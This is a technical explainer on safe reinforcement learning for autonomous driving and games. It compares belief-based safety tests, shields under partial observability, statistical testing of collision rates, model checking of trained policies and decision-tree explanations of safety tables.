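Bouton and colleagues form the belief with five recurrent neural networks, whose internal memory changes with every observation. At each step, a network receives the observed states of the learning car, the other car, the pedestrian and an obstacle. It predicts the states of the other car and the pedestrian, and the probability that each is present.

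The training data were 3,000 simulated runs of 40 seconds, with an obstacle at a random place beside the road. Each network started from different random weights and learned from a different part of the data, so their predictions differ where the observations are ambiguous. In one example, the networks predict different positions for a hidden car, and their predictions converge once it comes into view. While the learning car waits at the stop line, the predicted probability of a car behind the obstacle rises, because new cars appear at a constant rate in the simulation.

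The five predictions together serve as the belief. Bouton and colleagues give the averaging formula for Q-values but no formula for P_S(b,a), which they use in the safety test. Presumably they average P_S in the same way, with a weight of one-fifth for each prediction, but they don't explain how the probabilities of presence enter the average.

At a strict threshold, it matters that each of the five networks gives a probability that a hidden car is present. If each network only voted for or against a hidden car, the smallest chance above zero would be 20%, and a single vote for the car would lower the average for "go" to 0.859 and block it. With probabilities, the chance can be 1%, for example if one network gives 0.05 and the other four give 0.

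Bouton and colleagues point out that a particle filter, a standard tracking method that follows many weighted guesses, could also have produced the belief. They used networks because these might learn things that are hard to write down, such as how a driver brakes for a pedestrian, but they didn't compare the two methods. They also assume that the car always matches each reading to the right road user. Both the model checking and the agent's training use perfect observations instead of the belief.

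### More road users than the table has room for

Another car would make the joint driving table 793 times as large. Bouton and colleagues instead split the scene while the car is driving. Each small scene contains the learning car, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and the car uses the lowest success probability that any of them gives:

P_S(b,a) = min P_S(b_i,a), over all small scenes i

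The method always adds one absent car and one absent pedestrian, in case an undetected car or pedestrian appears. Three cars, two pedestrians and one obstacle therefore give 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 small scenes. The Q-values are also the minimum over these scenes.

Each scene requires a table lookup and a pass through the Q-network. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, the calculation took longer than the 0.1-second decision step. Bouton and colleagues suggest running the calculations in parallel or lengthening the step to as much as 0.5 seconds.

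Comparing the minimum with λ permits the same actions as the rule in their intersection paper, which requires an action to pass in every separate model. The two rules agree because an action's lowest value exceeds λ exactly when all its values do. The minimum also ranks the actions when none passes, which the fallback policy requires.

Taking the lowest success probability across road users doesn't account for their combined risk. Suppose twenty cars each pose an independent 0.5% risk of a collision. The lowest success probability is 0.995, so the action passes at a threshold of λ = 0.99, but the total risk is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%.

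Jansen and colleagues do combine the risks. They compute the risk from each ghost separately and apply the inclusion-exclusion principle, which for two ghosts gives

total risk = r₁ + r₂ − r₁ · r₂

The last term avoids counting twice the cases where both ghosts would catch Pac-Man. With twenty cars, this rule gives the correct 9.5% and blocks the action. It requires the collisions to be independent, as Jansen and colleagues assume for the ghosts. Independence is less likely for cars, since drivers react to one another and a wet road affects all of them.

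### Safe from each, but not from all

Adding up the risks still leaves a more basic problem. Each risk is calculated under the best plan against a single opponent, but Pac-Man can follow only one plan against all of them.

Suppose Pac-Man can enter a corridor with an exit at each end. One ghost is about to block the left exit and another the right. If the checker considers either ghost alone, Pac-Man can leave by the other exit, so the risk of entering is 0. The minimum of the two success probabilities is therefore 1, and inclusion-exclusion gives a total risk of 0 + 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, but the two ghosts together are certain to catch him.

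The same thing can happen at the intersection. Suppose a car from the left will hit the learning car if the learning car stops halfway, and a car from the right will hit it if it doesn't. "Go" gets a high value in the small scene with the car from the left, because the learning car can drive straight through, and in the scene with the car from the right, because it can stop halfway. Adding the pedestrian to both scenes doesn't help, since neither scene contains both cars.

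If each small model correctly describes how its road users move, the true success probability is at most the minimum and can be far lower. Jansen and colleagues attribute Pac-Man's trouble with three or four ghosts to the ten-step horizon. A longer horizon might not have been enough, because checking one ghost at a time can't detect that several are surrounding him.

Bouton and colleagues write that the minimum could also make the opposite error and be too conservative in crowded surroundings. For example, an approaching driver may be about to brake for a second pedestrian. In the small scene without that pedestrian, the driver keeps going, so the estimated danger is too high. Putting more road users into each small scene would reduce both errors but would require a much larger table.

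A designer could also test every action with the same follow-up plan, such as braking to a halt and staying there. If the plan depends only on the learning car's own position and speed, the collision risks from the separate models all refer to the same behaviour. Their sum is then an upper limit on the total risk, whether or not the collisions are independent. This would rule out many good actions, because the test assumes that the car won't react to other agents.

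### Five scenarios

Bouton and colleagues tested the complete system in five scenarios, each starting with the learning car at rest at a T-shaped intersection without stop signs:

| Scenario | Other road users | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| a | one car going straight | noisy |
| b | one car, hidden behind an obstacle at first | noisy |
| c | one car and one pedestrian | perfect |
| d | one car that yields if the learning car starts to go | perfect |
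| e | a stream of cars and pedestrians | noisy, with random obstacles |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 m for positions and 0.5 m/s for speeds. They compared five policies:

- a hand-written driver, using the sensor readings directly
- the same driver with the five networks
- the hand-written driver restricted by the safety test
- an ordinary deep Q-learning agent with a collision penalty of −1
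- the complete system

Neither policy with the safety test had a collision in 10,000 simulations. Without the test, the hand-written driver crashed more often in scenario a with the raw readings than with the networks. The ordinary learning agent also had the networks, but it drove more aggressively and crashed more often than the hand-written driver. In scenarios c and d, it was the fastest policy and had the most collisions.

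Crossing times were similar in scenarios a to d. In the crowded scenario e, the learned policies crossed in about half the time the hand-written rules took, and the complete system was about as fast as the ordinary learning agent. The safety test also prevented collisions when used with the hand-written rules, so it accounts for most of the safety, while learning mainly saved time in heavy traffic.

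In one run of scenario e, the car pulls into the intersection, waits in the middle for two pedestrians and then drives on. With more traffic, a plan like this could make the separate values conflict, although it caused no collisions here. Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 0.03%.

The comparison doesn't include the complete system without the networks, or with a separate table for each road user, so it isn't clear how much either averaging over five predictions or the joint model of a car and a pedestrian contributed to the system's safety.

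### Keeping track of what is possible

Other shields take into account that the agent may remain unsure which state it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks only the set of states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action and sensor reading, the shield updates this set to all the states that the action could have led to and that could have produced the reading. It permits an action only if, whatever reading follows, the agent still has a policy that certainly avoids every bad state and reaches the goal with probability 1.

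Building the shield requires knowing which transitions and readings are possible, but not how likely they are. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which supplies the method for computing the safe sets, stresses that these sets don't depend on the transition probabilities. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore don't affect the safe sets, as long as the list of possible transitions is right.

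At the parked van, this shield blocks "drive up", because the cyclist could then be on either side and neither way past is certain to be safe. The shield can also make gathering information worthwhile. In one of the test games, an agent has to avoid a faster robot that it often can't see. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the robot might be close, the shield blocks the risky moves, and the agent scans to narrow down where the robot is.

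Carr and colleagues trained a policy-gradient agent for 5,000 episodes in each of six small tasks. It violated the requirement in 3,153 episodes on average without the shield and never with it. They also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. When they gradually phased it out, so that the agent could learn from penalties for unsafe actions, the figures were 27 and 5. An agent can therefore learn much of what a shield enforces, but its safety is no longer guaranteed once the shield is removed.

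Like the game-based shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, this one ignores how unlikely a danger is, so it would block "go" even if the chance of a hidden car were tiny. The number of possible sets also grows exponentially with the number of states, and 20 states already give more than a million. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, therefore divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border so that the shield can check moves out of it. They report shields for environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also computes safe regions in separate factors for large models.

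### Testing an action against a set of states

A compromise is to ignore only the least likely states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single prediction with a set of predictions. The set contains the true answer with a chosen probability if new data resemble the calibration data. The paper's shield permits an action only if it would be permitted in every state in the set.

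A test of this method used a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network sorts each camera image into one of 15 states, one for each combination of five distances from the line and three headings. Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99.5% made the sets of possible states larger, so the robot less often left the taxiway or turned too far. But it got stuck more often, because no action was safe in every state in the set.

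Scarbro and colleagues aim for a guarantee that assumes perfect perception after the present step, so it has the same gap as averaging. The calibration data must also match the situations the robot meets while the shield restricts it. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place and recalibrating, but leave this for future work.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this dependence by estimating how often the sensor gives each reading in each true state. These probabilities don't change if the robot starts visiting some states more often. Because the estimates come from limited data, each is an interval, which leads to a set of beliefs instead of one. An action passes if, under every belief in the set, the probability that it is permitted in the true state is at least β. Unlike averaging over P_S, this test treats an action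 that narrowly fails in some state the same as one that is certain to cause a crash there.

In their worked example, an action is safe in state 1 and unsafe in state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

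and the highest is 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the action. A single belief computed from the midpoints of the intervals gives 0.73 and would permit it.

Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the intervals contain the true sensor probabilities, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. Here γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps the agent in the safe set for one more step. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the strictest setting in their experiments, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%.

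They compared several shields on the taxiing task and on a grid with obstacles, where the agent has to distinguish 50 states using only three possible readings. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures. A run is stuck when no action passes the shield, because these shields have no fallback policy.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
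|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Sample of the possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| All possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Possible states only, as in Carr and colleagues | – | nearly all | 1–2% | 98–99% |

Considering all possible beliefs led to fewer failures than considering a single belief, but on the grid it left 14% of runs both safe and unstuck, compared with 32% for a single belief. Each result comes from 200 runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. In a separate comparison on the taxiing task, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the shield that considers all beliefs failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

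No shield did best in every task. In a task where the agent must also watch its fuel, a simple shield that uses only the latest reading kept about 97% of runs safe, while the shields that track beliefs avoided all failures only by getting stuck much more often. Computing the full set of beliefs was practical for the two models with 16 and 50 states but not for two others with 82 and 344, and the driving table has about 23 million states.

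## Testing the constrained agent, and what experiments found

A constrained agent can crash because the table of success probabilities is wrong, or because a correct table still lets it take too many small risks. It can also be safe but useless because it has learned badly. To tell these faults apart, a designer can first run an untrained agent, then simulate the trained one, and finally use a model checker to compute the risk of the finished policy.

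### Random permitted actions

Bouton and colleagues tested an agent that picks at random among the permitted actions at every step. It has no Q-values, so if it collides too often, the fault must be in the table or in how the program uses it. For example, the grid may be too coarse, or the program may look up the wrong state. This agent never collided in 10,000 simulations of each of three scenarios. It took between 76 and 87 steps on average to get across, at least three times as many as the trained constrained agent.

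They take this as evidence that the constrained agent will be safe even early in training, when its choices are close to random. That seems right for early training, but a trained agent can be more dangerous than a random one because it may consistently prefer the riskiest permitted action. In the example of the hundred crossings from the section on whole episodes, a car that chose at random finished with probability 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a car that always went quickly.

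A harsher test is an agent that always takes the permitted action with the lowest success probability. The model checker can also compute the worst case. The designer removes the blocked actions from the model, keeps only the fallback action where nothing is permitted, and uses the query `Pmax=? [ F "collision" ]` to find the highest probability of a collision. This is an upper limit for every agent that obeys the test, trained or not. If it is low enough, the designer knows before training that no such agent can exceed the acceptable risk in the model. A high limit, such as the 63% at the hundred crossings, means that some agent could reach that collision probability, though the trained agent's may be lower.

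Single entries in the table are also easy to check. For an entry of 0.98, 1,000 simulations of taking that action and then following the fallback policy should usually give between 971 and 989 successes. If they give 940, something is wrong with the table.

### Four agents at the intersection

For the trained agent, Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999 and simulated three scenarios, with one pedestrian, one car, or both. They compared the random agent and the constrained learner with a hand-written driver, which follows rules similar to those of the other cars, and with an ordinary deep Q-learning agent that receives a penalty for collisions. Each agent drove 10,000 times in each scenario. The table gives the share of runs with a collision and the average number of steps to the goal:

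| Agent | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permitted actions | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
| Ordinary learning | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Constrained learning | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |

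With both a car and a pedestrian, the ordinary agent collided 96 times and the constrained agent never did, but the constrained agent took 28% longer. With one car, it took 52% longer. Presumably the test stops it from entering gaps in the traffic that the ordinary agent enters, occasionally crashing as a result.

With one pedestrian, the constrained agent was safer and 24% faster. Bouton and colleagues don't explain why. The ordinary agent may have ended up too cautious in some situations and too bold in others because it had to learn from crashes how close it could come to a pedestrian. The constrained agent got this limit from the table and only had to learn to drive fast.

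With one pedestrian, the ordinary learned agent collided 63 times and the hand-written driver 5 times. This contradicts Bouton and colleagues' conclusion that both learned agents were safer and faster than the hand-written driver.

The scenario with both the car and the pedestrian used two separate tables, so 0.9999 is not a prediction for the joint scene. Leaving out the driver's reaction to the pedestrian may also account for some of the extra time.

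In the same scenario, they also compared the agents during training. Both received a reward of 1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and no penalty per step. The constrained agent never collided and accumulated as much reward as the ordinary one. With varied penalties, the constrained agent reached combinations of safety and speed that the ordinary agent never reached.

### What zero collisions prove

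If the true probability of a collision is p in every run, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, one sets this to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 runs, the limit is about 0.0003, three times the risk of 0.0001 that one might infer from the threshold. If the true rate were 0.0002, the runs would still have a 14% chance of producing no collisions. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

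To confirm a rate below 0.0001, the designer needs about 30,000 runs without a collision. (The section on estimated probabilities gave 37,000 for the same rate because it allowed only a 2.5% chance of error.) The number rises if the designer wants to allow for a few collisions:

| Collisions in the test | Runs needed for a 95% limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
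| 3 | about 77,500 |

The designer has to choose a row before starting the runs. A designer who plans 30,000 runs, sees a collision and then continues to 47,400 gets two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%.

A car that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. Even a car with a true collision rate of 0.00005 per run, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a collision. At a rate of 0.00001, the chance is 74%.

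The constrained agent had no collisions in 30,000 runs across the three scenarios. At 95% confidence, its average collision rate is therefore just below 0.0001 at most, although the rate in any one scenario could be as high as 0.0003. The reach-avoid requirement also says the car must reach its goal, but the results give only collisions and average times, not the share of runs that reached the goal.

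Simulation is much better at comparing agents than at confirming that an agent meets a strict threshold. If the ordinary and constrained agents were equally likely to crash, 96 collisions against none would be practically impossible.

Testing also helps find faults, especially if the runs start close to danger. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) gives a test plan for a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The testers run 500 random trials and another 250 that start with the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from an obstacle. If the vehicle passes every trial, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.6% in random trials and 1.2% in trials that start near an obstacle. These limits are far too loose for a threshold of 0.9999, and the plan continues with model checking in PRISM.

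### Computing the risk of the finished policy

The table made before training can't predict how the trained car will drive, because its driving depends on Q-values that don't exist yet. After training, a model checker can compute the risk of the learned policy without sampling any runs.

Once the policy is fixed, the MDP has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, a model with only one set of next-state probabilities per state:

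Pr(s′ | s) = Σ π(a|s) · Pr(s′ | s,a)

The sum runs over all actions a, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes a in state s.

Take the crossing from the section on value iteration, with λ = 0.85, so that both actions are permitted while a pedestrian is present. Suppose the trained agent goes 20% of the time in that state and waits otherwise, and always goes once the crosswalk is clear. With the pedestrian present, the next step leads to the goal with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, to a crash with probability 0.02, and to each of the two ordinary states with probability 0.4. The agent's success probability V therefore satisfies

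V = 0.18 + 0.4 · V + 0.4 · 0.999

which gives V = 0.966. The table contains 0.999 for the same state, because the safest car would wait. The agent's risk is 3.4% instead of 0.1%, even though every action it takes is permitted.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build such a chain step by step. Starting from the initial state, their program asks the neural network for its action probabilities, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for every new state. Storm then computes the probability of the requirement. They tested agents trained with PPO on three small games:

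| Game and event | Likeliest action only | Actual policy | Highest over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken gets across the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: a climber hits a falling object | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

In Freeway, some policy gets the chicken across with probability 1.0, but the trained agent succeeds only 70% of the time. A success probability computed before training would be based on that policy's 1.0. These agents had no test restricting their actions, so the gap could be smaller for a constrained agent, but an action test alone can't show how small.

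In Crazy Climber, an agent that always takes its most likely action never collides, but the actual policy, which sometimes picks other actions, is certain to collide eventually. Small risks probably add up because there is no step limit. The designer therefore has to check the policy as it will run. The trained car of Bouton and colleagues always takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value, so its most likely action in each state is the only one it takes.

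The check has to include the table and the fallback policy as well as the network. COOL-MC, a tool that connects policies to Storm, replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). So if a designer only deletes the blocked actions from the model, the tool may check a different agent from the one that will drive the car.

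Gross uses the tool on small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly, without training. In one run, the language model edited a network until it chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a dataset, but the edits broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. Storm detected this, and one more round of edits with feedback from the model checker fixed it. The requirement therefore needs to be checked even when most decisions are good, because a few bad ones may lie on a path that the agent often takes. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) similarly notes that errors can compound over a long run even if the policy is locally robust at every step.

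The size of the network hardly matters for this method, because the program uses only the network's outputs. The number of states matters more. For Avoidance, building and checking the chain took 22 minutes for 15,625 states with the actual policy, and 1.5 seconds for 625 states with only the most likely action. At the speeds Gross and Spieker report for policies with one action per state, the driving model's 23 million states would take between about 16 hours and five and a half days, though a trained car would reach only some of them.

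The method also requires a finite list of states and a policy without memory. It can't be applied unchanged to the car with noisy sensors, because that car's recurrent networks retain information about past observations. For a car on a continuous road, the checker would test the network only at the grid points.

MOSAIC, an earlier method from Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covers the space between the points. It divides the continuous states into boxes, splits each box until the network takes the same action everywhere within each piece, and computes which boxes the system could enter next. The result is an MDP that includes everything the real system can do, so its highest failure probability is an upper limit on the real system's. If the limit is too high for some starting states, MOSAIC further splits the boxes containing them.

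The experiments tested the method on balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, where each action was accidentally carried out twice with probability 0.2. The calculation covered only seven steps and took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The trained car needs about 28 steps to turn left, so the method would have to become much faster to cover a whole run.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

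Jansen and colleagues measured what their ten-step shield does while an agent is learning. Pac-Man gets 10 points for each dot, loses 1 point per step, and receives 500 points for eating all the dots or −500 for being caught. The table shows averages over 300 training games, without and with the shield:

| Maze, ghosts | Time to build the shield | Score without → with | Games won without → with |
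|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | 584 s | −359.6 → 535.3 | 4% → 84% |
| 17 × 6, two | 1,072 s | −195.6 → 253.9 | 4% → 40% |
| 17 × 10, three | 3,681 s | −220.8 → −40.5 | 1% → 7% |
| 27 × 25, four | 19,941 s | −129.3 → 339.9 | 0% → 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score by almost 470 points, to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it. Every game therefore ended with Pac-Man being caught, which the shield was supposed to prevent and which loses 500 points. To reach that average despite the penalty, he must have eaten at least 84 dots per game, compared with at least 37 without the shield, so the shield did let him survive for longer.

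This makes the score a poor measure of safety. The shielded agent was still caught in 93% of games with three ghosts and 16% with one. These figures are consistent with the calculations, which cover only the next ten steps.

The warehouse results follow the same pattern. A fork-lift truck gains 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 point per step. It also gains 500 points for delivering everything and loses 500 for a collision. Without a shield, the truck averaged −186 points and completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised its average to −27.6 points and its completion rate to 31%. With eight crossings shielded, it averaged 420 points and completed 71% of its runs, and the other 29% ended in a collision. Jansen and colleagues give no construction times for the warehouse.

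Shielded agents also reportedly need far fewer episodes to learn, but that count excludes the time spent building the shield. If crashing during training does no harm, an unshielded agent could use that time to practise.

### What these comparisons leave out

The unshielded Pac-Man was a weak baseline. The learner in both versions receives only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost is imminent, and whether a ghost is one step away. Jansen and colleagues describe the resulting agents as basic reflex controllers. An agent with these inputs can't plan ten steps ahead however long it trains, so part of the improvement may come from the shield's access to information that the learner lacked.

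In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer used a stronger learner, PPO. On a slippery grid with lava, they compared ordinary training with shields that permit a risk of 0.01 or 0.001, averaging five training runs for each. Both shields led to high rewards early on and few violations, while the ordinary agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. In a second task, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. With a shield that permitted no risk, it quickly learned to reach the goal, but the ordinary agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

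But plain PPO was again the only comparison. None of these three papers tests a learner designed to respect a safety limit or reports how well the fallback policy does on its own, which would show how much the learning adds. A planner using the same model would be another useful comparison. With one pedestrian, the driving model has only 29,580 states, so one could calculate the fastest policy within the permitted actions and see how close the learner comes to it.

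The driving experiment also gives only one set of results per agent and scenario, at one value of the threshold λ. Ten thousand simulations measure how safely one trained network drives, but a second network trained in the same way might drive differently. Results for several values of λ would show how much slower the agent drives for each gain in safety.

The most important omission is a test of what happens when the model doesn't match the world. The simulated drivers and pedestrians of Bouton and colleagues follow the same rules as those in the model used to produce the table. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the game, so the two match by construction. That is good engineering, but the experiment can't show what happens when the model is wrong. Jansen and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they learn the ghosts' behaviour in small mazes and use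 it in larger ones. However, they don't separate the effect of errors in the learned behaviour from the effect of the short horizon.

Checking the finished policy with the same transition model doesn't help here either. A designer could instead keep the table the same and change the simulator so that, for instance, one driver in fifty fails to yield to pedestrians or reacts a second late. If the random agent starts to crash in these simulations, the table depends on an assumption that real drivers may not satisfy.

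### Reading a table with millions of entries

An expert might notice a wrong assumption by looking at the table, but nobody can read 94 million success probabilities. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a table into small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the state. They first sort the states into four categories:

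- Safe: every action passes the test.
- Critical: some actions pass and others don't.
- Dangerous: no action passes, but nothing bad has happened yet.
- Unsafe: the violation has already occurred.

One tree explains which category a state belongs to. In the paper's example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, and the state is critical because they are between 3 and 10 metres apart. A second tree covers only the states in that branch of the first tree and explains which actions are permitted. Here only braking is permitted, because the car is less than 5 metres from the obstacle.

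If the user asks why keeping the same speed is unsafe, the program shows that the car would move to position 5 and then hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked from there. When outcomes depend on chance, the program assumes the safest actions after the blocked one and lists the most probable accidents until their total probability exceeds the permitted risk. On a frozen lake with holes, for example, the permitted risk was 0.075, and the accidents shown for one blocked move had a total probability of 0.08.

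The trees are much smaller than the tables. The largest table, for a three-lane highway with variable speed, has 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole table has 555 nodes, the tree of categories has 57, and the trees for individual branches have 45 on average. Computing this shield took 50 seconds, and learning a tree took at most 17.4 seconds in the highway scenarios.

The tree of categories reproduces the table's classification exactly, so a designer can use it to look for mistakes. If a branch classified every state with an empty road as safe, whatever the car's speed, the designer might realise that the model leaves out road users who haven't appeared yet.

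To keep the trees small, the user may have to supply useful questions, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The driving table is also about 400 times as large as the largest one in these experiments. Its explanations of single actions could become unwieldy, because the other car and the pedestrian can move in nine equally likely combinations at every step. Any particular ten-step accident has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 billion, so only about 350,000 of them together would exceed a permitted risk of 0.0001.

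Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable an explanation is by counting the nodes in the tree, and they leave a user study for future work. They also plan to focus on the states the trained agent visits often, since it rarely uses the whole table.
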